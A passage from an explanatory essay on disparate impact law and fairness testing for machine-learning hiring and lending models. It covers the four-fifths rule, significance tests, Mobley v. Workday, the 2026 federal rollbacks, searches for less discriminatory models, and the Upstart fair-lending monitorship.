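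At the second stage, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A fairness guarantee is almost no evidence of this, because a model can select men and women at equal rates and be useless at finding good workers. The employer needs a validation study. The federal guidelines of 1978, which also contain the four-fifths rule, recognise three kinds:

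- A criterion-related study shows that people with higher scores do better at the job.
- A content study shows that the test samples the work itself.
- A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job requires.

A criterion-related validation study suits a model trained on performance ratings. If the ratings are reliable, the model's accuracy on the safety data could form part of that study. But retraining a model to satisfy a constraint changes how it ranks people, so the employer should validate the new version separately.

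Burrows gives the example of a trucking company that refused to hire women as drivers because of an unvalidated test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully. The EEOC obtained relief for the women in 2021.

At the third stage, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that serves its purpose with less disparity. Training under a fairness constraint is weak evidence for the employer at this stage, as it is for necessity in EU law, because the applicant's expert may find another model with less disparity and similar accuracy.

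### When the four-fifths rule and significance disagree

Title VII sets no figure for how large a disparity must be. The four-fifths rule measures its size, while courts often ask whether it is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would plausibly produce if the practice had the same effect on both groups. A common test divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

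Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. If there is no real difference, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so courts and experts often treat a value of about 2 as the threshold.

| Applicants per group | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 7 (7%) | 0.70 | 0.8 |
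| 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 4,800 (48%) | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| 650 | 260 (40%) | 234 (36%) | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| 3,700 | 1,480 (40%) | 1,332 (36%) | 0.90 | 3.5 |

The employer with 100 applicants per group fails the four-fifths benchmark, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80. The employer with 10,000 per group passes comfortably, but a gap as large as its own would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

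The last two rows show the model from the earlier sample-size calculation. With 650 people per group, it just passed the approximate safety test for a ratio of 0.8, and the gap in selection rates is not statistically significant. With the 3,700 people per group that the exact guarantee needed, the model's lower selection rate for women is well beyond what chance would explain. An employer that collects enough data to prove its ratio is above 0.8 may therefore also create the evidence an applicant needs to prove a disparity.

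The two results are consistent because the safety test checks whether the gap is larger than the employer's limit, while the significance test checks whether there is any gap. A tighter limit such as 0.95 would help, but in a large enough sample even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Workday, whose hiring software many large employers use, handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, according to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Employers made about 27 million offers that year. If men and women had each submitted half the applications, and all the applications were independent, a gap of 0.01 percentage points in the offer rate would have been statistically significant.

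This is a good reason to consider practical significance as well, but employers can't count on every court doing so. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a hair drug test that more than 99% of white police officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed, an impact ratio of about 0.99. The court still held that the statistically significant gap was enough for the first stage.

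Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists have mistaken the rule for the law. Researchers turned one rule of thumb from a longer legal test into a metric called "disparate impact", and popular fairness software spread it. The experiment on Brazilian students used the same name for its limit of 0.8.

The criticism is fair, because a developer who sees "disparate impact: passed" could easily conclude that the model is lawful, when the software has checked only one rough indicator relevant to the first stage. The ratio is still worth measuring, but a plainer name such as "impact ratio" would avoid the confusion.

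### A balanced result does not excuse a discriminatory step

An employer might try to correct a biased screening step by favouring the disadvantaged group later. The Supreme Court rejected this as a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut state agency required a passing score on a written test for promotion to supervisor. Black candidates passed much less often than white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates.

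| | 48 Black candidates | 259 white candidates | Black candidates' rate ÷ white candidates' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The state replied that its "bottom line" was fair. The Court held, five to four, that this was no defence, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded.

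Justice Powell argued in dissent that because a disparate impact claim depends on a group's results, an employer should be able to defend itself with the group's results. He also warned that employers might abandon tests or adopt quotas. His consistency argument has some force, but group figures are used in these cases to show that a barrier is suspect, and someone who failed an irrelevant test has lost a promotion regardless of how the rest of the group did.

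A constraint only on final decisions therefore leaves the employer open to legal challenges over earlier stages of selection. Suppose a model shortlists 50% of men and 38% of women, and recruiters then hire enough women from the shortlist to equalise the final hiring rates. Even if a guarantee about those final rates is valid, the women whom the model rejected could still challenge the model.

The employer should instead set a limit for every step that can eliminate people, and another for the final result. The final limit is necessary because small disparities multiply across steps. Three steps with an impact ratio of 0.9 each would all pass a limit of 0.8, but the overall ratio would be 0.73. With three steps, the employer has to divide δ among four limits, and the samples shrink after each step. If 3,700 men apply and 40% pass the first step, only 1,480 remain for testing the second.

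The test in *Teal* eliminated everyone who failed it. A model feature may lower an applicant's score while other features offset the effect, so it is less obviously a "step". An applicant would probably do better to challenge the model as a whole.

The 1978 guidelines are more lenient than *Teal*. Under them, federal agencies normally do not examine each step of a process that has no adverse impact overall. This policy governs which cases the agencies pursue and gives the employer no defence against an applicant who sues.

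### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy"). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate impact in their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department began removing disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

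The biggest change to binding rules so far concerns credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements it. Since 1977 that regulation had recognised an "effects test" based on *Griggs*. The CFPB's final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

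Under the new rule, a lender may not design or apply neutral criteria as proxies for race or sex with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people. This leaves a large gap for machine learning, because a model can learn to rely on a proxy without anyone at the lender intending or noticing it.

Two non-profit groups and two companies that analyse lending models for bias sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics covers effects as well as intentions. They also point out that Congress considered but did not pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have restricted the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB answers that the best reading of the text does not include disparate impact, so it did not need to consider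 the Act's purpose.

The plaintiffs' argument from the wording looks weak. "On the basis of" can just as naturally mean "because of", and the Office of Legal Counsel cites a Supreme Court ruling that "based on" refers to a cause. The history helps the plaintiffs more, since lenders and regulators worked with the effects test for almost fifty years. But courts usually give limited weight to bills that failed. Consumer Finance Monitor says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB if the case reaches it.

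The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it applies while the case continues. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027.

The two companies among the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, say they have already lost work because lenders are reducing their compliance efforts. They have an interest in the outcome, but the claim is plausible because some lenders buy fairness testing out of fear of being sued.

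The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It argued that the reports are burdensome and unnecessary for enforcement. Ending them would make little difference to checks on a hiring model, because they cover employees but not rejected applicants.

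The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a plan to end that requirement too. This plan could matter more, because if employers stop recording which group applicants belong to, nobody can run a safety test on their applicants or check one later.

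### The Justice Department's narrower test

In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that courts should read Title VII much more narrowly.

According to the opinion, nearly every job requirement affects one group more than another, so an employer who might be liable for any such disparity has a reason to hire by numbers. On this argument, the Constitution does not allow the government to push employers into racial discrimination that it could not practise itself. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam, on which white candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate impact claim. To avoid putting pressure on employers to hire by numbers, the opinion treats disparate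 impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination.

That changes all three stages. The applicant must prove, from her first filing onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity. The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and tests and other selection procedures count as job-related if they have any plausible connection with the job. The applicant's alternative must work just as well and cost no more, and if it is reasonably debatable whether it meets both conditions, the employer wins.

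An employer would seldom need a fairness guarantee under this version of the test, because almost any trained hiring model has some plausible connection with the job. Under the opinion, statistics can still be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, so selection rates would still have some use. A neutral change made to alter the racial balance also counts as intentional discrimination under the opinion, which is a risk for employers that enforce a fairness constraint.

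The narrower reading fits poorly with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, though they are much the same as the requirements the Supreme Court struck down in 1971. The Office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of hidden intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court's stated reason was the effect of the requirements, and it explicitly accepted that a lack of intent would not save them.

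A similar problem arises at the third stage, where the opinion quotes the statute but inserts the words "an equally effective" in brackets before "alternative employment practice". The phrase comes from a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined, and from *Wards Cove*. The 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as of 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. Whether an alternative must be exactly as effective as the original practice is therefore more open than the quotation suggests.

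In a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that Title VII does not demand racial proportionality, and that the Office of Legal Counsel offers no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Burrows makes the related point that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects people of every race and sex equally.

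*Ricci* is some evidence that an employer can overreact, but New Haven lost that case, so employers could already be held liable for overreacting. One case can't show how often fear of disparate impact claims leads employers to use quotas. Kim and Johnson also stress that the opinion has no special authority outside the executive branch. A judge may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

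The EEOC is withdrawing the guidelines. It planned to publish the final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and no outcome had emerged by early December. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, says it has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. In October the EEOC also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

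Without the guidelines, the four-fifths rule would lose its official status at the EEOC, and employers would lose a recognised way to prove that a test is valid. According to National Law Review, courts may continue to use the same validation principles because they reflect decades of research and case law, and employers should keep their records.

### What the agencies cannot change

Only Congress can amend Title VII, and the EEOC can make binding rules under it only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The three-stage test stays in the statute whatever happens to the guidelines, and applicants can still bring claims themselves. A later administration could also resume enforcement.

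The Office of Legal Counsel says that the constitutional objections in its opinion do not apply to the separate federal law on age discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under that law in 2005, but employers have an easier defence under it, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Disparate impact claims also remain available under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act covers them, but it added safeguards, including a "robust causality requirement", and warned against basing liability on a statistical disparity alone. A bank that uses similar models for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate impact claim over the mortgages, even though the new CFPB rule excludes such claims under the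 Equal Credit Opportunity Act. State lending laws may allow claims over both kinds of loan.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him, some within hours.

Workday was not the employer, so Mobley argues that it is liable as the employers' "agent" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2024. It has allowed disparate impact claims but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

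The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

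Much of the current dispute concerns the first stage, particularly whether there is a single practice to challenge. The case involves three features. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, neither a fairness guarantee nor proof of a disparity for one employer's settings would apply to another's.

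Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data obtained from Workday did not include it. These gaps seriously weaken the age claim, and the missing data shows why the recordkeeping rules matter.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not an employer used one of the features (112 did and nearly 500 did not). But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their experiences would look alike even if the features made a large difference. A better test would compare each group's selection rates at similar employers with the features on and off.

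According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge ruled in mid-2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data from Workday's bias tests of its software, so the plaintiffs will not see it. National Law Review advises employers to run their own analyses through lawyers so that privilege covers them too. Privilege protects a company that finds a problem, but it makes a good result harder to use, because a company generally can't rely on a privileged test in court while hiding the details from the other side.

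## Searching for a less discriminatory model

When an employer uses a machine-learning model, the obvious less discriminatory alternative is another model trained on the same data. Such models are often easy to find, because a prediction problem rarely has a single best model.

### Why equally accurate models differ

If a model judges ten applicants and gets eight right, its two mistakes could fall on any of 45 pairs of people. Its accuracy is 80% in every case, but the selection rates for men and women depend on which applicants it misjudges. Women's selection rate is lower if the model rejects two suitable women than if it rejects two suitable men.

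Different models can perform the same task with similar accuracy, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain that unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, another model with similar accuracy will distribute its errors differently. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that equally accurate models can also reach the same predictions in different ways. Choosing among models that make the same predictions doesn't help a rejected applicant, because selection rates change only when predictions differ.

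The differences come from ordinary development choices, such as which features to include, how deep to make a decision tree, or which random seed to use. A developer who compares models only on accuracy chooses more or less by chance among models with nearly equal accuracy, and may pick one that is much worse for women.

### Two ways to set up the search

The training methods described so far put a limit on disparity and then look for the most accurate model:

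minimise error(θ) subject to disparity(θ) ≤ limit

A developer can also put a floor under accuracy, which is the same as a ceiling on error, and look for the smallest disparity:

minimise disparity(θ) subject to error(θ) ≤ ceiling

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) offers one method that maximizes accuracy under a cap on disparity and another that minimizes disparity while keeping accuracy above a floor. Zafar and colleagues write that the second ensures compliance with the business necessity clause of anti-discrimination law. This claim is too strong, because a court may doubt that the accuracy measure reflects a real business need. But the accuracy floor fits the legal question better than the disparity cap, because the law sets no numerical limit on disparity and courts consider whether a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

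It may also be easier to use. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that a bank can readily name an acceptable default rate but may not know what difference in risk scores between groups is acceptable.

### How FaiRS works

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova's method, FaiRS (Fairness in the Rashomon Set), uses an accuracy floor. It has three steps:

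1. Take the current model as a benchmark and decide how much worse a replacement may be. If the benchmark's average error is 0.200 and the tolerance is 1%, every model of the chosen type with an error of at most 0.202 is a "good model".
2. Find the smallest and largest disparity among the good models. Comparing the benchmark with this range shows how much of its disparity was avoidable.
3. Return the good model whose disparity is closest to zero.

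There are usually too many good models to list, so the software minimises

disparity + λ × (error − permitted error)

The algorithm raises λ when the error is above the allowed limit, lowers it when the error is below the limit, and repeats. This produces a mixture of models, which a final step can reduce to at most two, each with a probability of being used. This is awkward in practice because an applicant's result could depend on which model the software draws.

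Coston and colleagues used FaiRS to audit the COMPAS reoffending score. Their good models used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and had an error on the training data within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for Black defendants than for white ones.

| Defendants compared | Lowest gap among good models | Highest gap among good models | COMPAS |
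|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any of the good models, which is strong evidence that much of its disparity was avoidable. However, the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail. Among people with the same outcome, every good model still gave Black defendants higher scores on average. Removing that gap would have reduced accuracy, at least for models with only these two features.

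The researchers also tried FaiRS on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded only 45% of them, so the researchers simulated defaults to have an outcome for every applicant. When FaiRS filled in the missing outcomes with predictions, it reduced the gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and the rest, and it ranked applicants about as well as the benchmark did. Tests on funded applicants alone understated the disparity of every method, so a lender that searches using only its own borrowers' data could choose the wrong model.

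### Does a 0.2-point loss of accuracy matter?

Suppose an employer's current model, A, is 81.0% accurate and has an impact ratio of 0.72. A search finds model B, which is 80.8% accurate and has an impact ratio of 0.86. Both results come from the same 5,000 test cases, half of them women, and both models select 40% of the men.

A is right about 4,050 people and B about 4,040. The ten-person difference can come only from people on whom the models disagree. A selects 720 women and B selects 860, so they disagree about at least 140 people. If they disagree about exactly 140, A is right about 75 of them and B about 65. The standard test for such pairs asks whether a fair coin could plausibly give that split:

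z = (75 − 65) / √140 ≈ 0.85

This z is far below the usual threshold of about 2, and any further disagreement would make it smaller. So 5,000 cases can't show that A is really more accurate, but they are easily enough to show that B selects more women, since chance would almost never produce 140 changes in the same direction.

But B may still be worse. The 95% range for the difference runs from B being 0.3 points more accurate to B being 0.7 points less accurate. With about 27,000 test cases and the same pattern of results, the 0.2-point gap would be statistically significant. Because significance depends on the amount of test data, it can't show whether the gap matters. To judge that, someone has to estimate what two extra mistakes per 1,000 people would cost the business.

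An employer knows its own costs best, but in a lawsuit the court decides whether to accept the employer's definition of performance. Black and colleagues warn courts against simply accepting a company's definition. Each extra requirement reduces the number of models that qualify, so a company could define its needs so narrowly that no alternative model is left.

The legal standard is also unsettled. According to Black and colleagues, some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". The Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected "equally effective" for housing cases. In two investigations of car lenders, the CFPB identified alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, by contrast, reasonable doubt about model B would probably be enough to save model A.

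An employer could prepare for this argument by deciding before the search how much accuracy it can afford to lose. With a margin of one point, it could run a safety test on the loss. If the models disagree about 140 people, the 95% upper bound is

0.2 + 100 × 1.645 × √140 / 5,000 ≈ 0.6 points

and B passes. If they disagree about 1,000 people, the bound is 1.2 points and the employer needs more data.

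### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that because a less discriminatory model almost always exists, courts should ask what reasonable steps the company took to find one. Companies have the data and already compare many versions of a model for accuracy, so measuring disparity as well adds little work. Finding a less discriminatory model is much harder for applicants. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), which studies how a claimant with limited resources could test for an alternative, notes that the straightforward methods need the trained model or much of its training data.

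Under their proposal, a company whose model has a disparate impact could not call the model necessary unless it had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one. The search would become part of the company's justification at the second stage. An applicant could still win at the third stage by finding an alternative the company had missed. New regulations could also require companies to search before they use a model.

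There is some precedent for expecting employers to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, a federal appeals court held that a practice was a business necessity only if there was no acceptable alternative. The 1978 guidelines also call on employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. But in 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the worker's task, and Congress put that burden on the worker in the 1991 Act. Black and colleagues reply that some courts have still considered alternatives at the second stage, and that a model can hardly be "necessary" if an equally good one with less disparity was easy to find.

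This is a convincing argument for changing the law. It is harder to accept as a reading of the existing statute, because Congress gave alternatives a separate stage. The federal agencies that could have adopted the idea are also now moving in the opposite direction.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule that addresses critics' objection that a search could go on forever. The company states how much it costs to train another model and how much a reduction in disparity is worth. For example, if a model costs $500 to train and a one-point reduction is worth $50,000, the company should stop when it expects the next model to reduce disparity by less than a further 0.01 points. After each model, the software calculates an upper bound on the expected improvement from training another. The bound holds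 with high probability no matter when the company stops.

On public credit and housing data, the expected gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. This is plausible because, if each model is an independent draw from the same process, the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far.

The rule addresses the complaint about endless retraining, but a company that puts a very low value on reducing disparity can stop almost immediately. The bound also covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so it can't show whether different features would have helped more.

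### Improvements that disappear on new data

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a better result on known data proves very little. Suppose a court measures accuracy on an employer's old records and disparity on its recent applicants. A rule that selects exactly the suitable people in the old records and every recent applicant has perfect accuracy and no disparity, but it is useless. No reasonable court would accept it, but a complex model can memorise data in much the same way without anyone noticing.

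Even in an honest search, the selected model's gap looks smaller than it is. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, measured with a typical error of 2 points, and the errors are independent, the best-looking model will appear to have a gap of about 5 points. Its gap on new applicants will still be 10. Testing all the models on the same people makes their errors more alike, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Running a separate safety test on the selected model corrects it.

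Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the improvement holds on new records. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, sampled up to 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on one set of records and checked it on another. On census income data, the selected models still had smaller gaps than the average candidate on the second set. The reduction was 4.5 points for the decision tree and 1 point for random forests trained on resampled data. The random forests also performed slightly better, while logistic regression lost some performance. On the much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already small, no search produced a significant reduction.

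The search often missed the model that turned out to have the smallest gap. With resampled random forests on the census data, it picked that model only 37% of the time. Black and colleagues suggest that if a company found a fairer model and rejected it, that could be evidence against the company. Laufer and colleagues caution that a company searching in good faith will sometimes reject models that later prove fairer. Courts could allow for this by asking which model looked better on the data the company had at the time.

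A court faces a further difficulty because both sides may have seen all the data by the time of a lawsuit. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the court has to judge whether an alternative model can reasonably be expected to work on new people, and should be wary if it is much more complex than the original. The applicant's expert could also finalize the alternative model and then run it on people who apply afterwards, which would give a clean measure of its selection rates but not its accuracy.

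### When a search finds nothing

One fairer model that holds up on new data is enough to show that an alternative exists. Showing that none exists is much harder. An employer might argue that because more men than women are suitable, any reduction in disparity must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only above a certain level of performance. They measure performance as the share of suitable people selected minus λ times the share of unsuitable people selected, where λ is the weight on wrongly selecting someone. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the threshold is

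U* = 1 − min( n₁/n₊ , λn₂/n₋ ) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. In the earlier example with 100 men and 100 women, of whom 50 and 30 were suitable, setting λ to 1 gives

U* = 1 − min( 100/80 , 100/120 ) × 0.2 ≈ 0.83

The model with equal error rates selected 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable ones, so its score was 0.60. A shortlist with equal selection rates could therefore have performed at least as well. The theorem disproves the claim that such a shortlist is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't provide a model that would produce one, and the available features may not be good enough to build that model.

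The difficulty of the search is a poor defence for a company that misses a large improvement. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But they also prove that a company with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the best rule as it liked.

An exact search is possible for simple models. Laufer and colleagues describe a method by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, designed for lending, that uses mixed-integer programming to find less discriminatory linear classifiers while limiting both false positives and false negatives on a fixed data set. The solver can prove that it has found the best model in its class. If it finds no improvement, that is much better evidence that none exists in that class than 100 failed retrainings. But the result applies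 only to linear models on that data set, and a decision tree or an extra feature might still do better.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* proposes a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative to a company's model is at least as accurate for each group, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that such an alternative exists. Failing to reject it may only mean there was too little data, so the company can't use that result as proof that its model was the fairest available.

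### The Upstart monitorship

The lending platform Upstart allowed an unusually public search of this kind. Its model predicts default and early repayment, partly from borrowers' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center warned that using education data could lead to discrimination, particularly against communities of colour. That December, Upstart and the two groups appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. One of the monitor's technical partners, BLDS, is now among the plaintiffs suing the CFPB.

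Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants'. The monitor had set 90% as the threshold below which it would search for a less discriminatory model, so it tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusted the model's settings.

To judge the alternatives, it used Upstart's own confidential measure of prediction error. The current model's average error, measured on five parts of the data, had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor proposed that an alternative should count as performing equally well if its error was no more than 10 points higher. It focused on two candidates:

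| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both models would have raised approval rates for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor preferred Model 2 because Model 4 was outside the 10-point range. The profit figures are based on the assumption that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false.

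Upstart objected that the 10-point range would unacceptably reduce accuracy, which its lenders and investors pay for. It wanted to compare the two models directly on the same data, as it does when it considers an update.

Upstart's statistical test was better because it compared the two models directly, which cancels out the noise that affects both. The width of the monitor's range depends on the amount of testing. By the monitor's estimate, using 15 parts of the data instead of five would have narrowed the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely have qualified.

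But Upstart's test can't show whether a difference matters, and the monitor had some evidence that this one didn't. In a separate experiment, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans, though this result should be treated with caution because the monitor had used some of the later loans to choose the variables. Model 2 was also essentially as good as the current model at predicting default. However, Upstart typically updated its model for a gain of as little as one point, which suggests that it did value small improvements. A margin agreed in advance, measured in money or defaults, would have been a better standard than the one either side used.

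Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternatives when a group's ratio falls below 0.90. Because of the cost, it generally uses its newest search technique only for ratios below 0.80.

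Upstart refused to adopt the 10-point approach, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without the parties agreeing on another standard. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative has to match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart says its stricter standard can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. No court ruled on the dispute, and a federal court is now unlikely to decide the question for personal loans unless the lawsuit against the CFPB's new rule succeeds.

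## When enforcing the constraint is itself unequal treatment

An employer can't enforce a limit on sex disparities without data on sex, but discrimination law forbids treating people differently because of their sex. A man who loses a place on a shortlist because the employer wanted more women on it can sue too. His chances of winning depend largely on where in the process the employer used the data.

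### Four uses of a protected characteristic

1. **Measuring.** The employer trains a model without data on sex, then uses that data only to calculate selection rates.
2. **Choosing between models.** The employer trains several models without the data and picks one partly because its disparity is small.
3. **Training under a constraint.** The software uses data on sex while it searches for a model that meets the limit, but the finished model never receives an applicant's sex.
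4. **Deciding.** The finished system uses each applicant's sex, for example by setting a lower cut-off for women.

A Seldonian algorithm normally trains under a constraint, because candidate selection uses people's groups to predict whether a model will pass the safety test. The test itself only measures the model. OATH, the cryptographic system described earlier, uses separate cut-offs.

Suppose four men and four women apply for a job, and the employer shortlists four of them. The employer has a score for each applicant and knows who has worked part-time.

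| Applicant | Score | Has worked part-time | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Constraint in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 90 | no | shortlisted | shortlisted | shortlisted |
| Ben | 80 | no | shortlisted | shortlisted | rejected |
| Carl | 75 | no | shortlisted | rejected | rejected |
| Dan | 68 | yes | rejected | rejected | shortlisted |
| Eva | 70 | no | shortlisted | shortlisted | rejected |
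| Fay | 65 | yes | rejected | shortlisted | shortlisted |
| Gina | 60 | yes | rejected | rejected | shortlisted |
| Hana | 45 | yes | rejected | rejected | rejected |

With the same cut-off for everyone, the employer shortlists three men and one woman. To equalise the shortlisting rates, it could require 78 points from men and 63 from women. Carl would then lose his place to Fay, who scored ten points less. He would lose it because he is a man, since a woman with his score would be shortlisted.

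If the model can't use sex, the training software has to equalise the rates another way. Here it can add 25 points for part-time work, which three of the women but only one of the men have done. (A bonus below 20 points would leave more men than women on the shortlist.) The shortlist again has two men and two women, but Dan and Gina replace Ben and Eva. Eva would have been shortlisted without any constraint, so she lost her place because of a measure meant to help women. Someone reading the model would find no rule about sex, only a bonus for part-time work. In a real model the same effect could be spread over hundreds of features.

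*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrated this problem on simulated hiring data. Past hiring depended only on experience, and men had more of it. A model trained to equalise hiring rates learned to favour long hair, and it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience.

They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme and, to simulate bias, relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. In the test half of the data, the constraint turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections. Only five of the 43 were women whose other features resembled men's, but the constraint was the sole reason for their predicted rejection.

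Lipton and colleagues also prove that, with full knowledge of the population, using a separate cut-off for each group is the most accurate way to meet a limit on selection rates. This method keeps the ranking within each group intact, and anyone can see what it does. But American employment law forbids it more clearly than any other method.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

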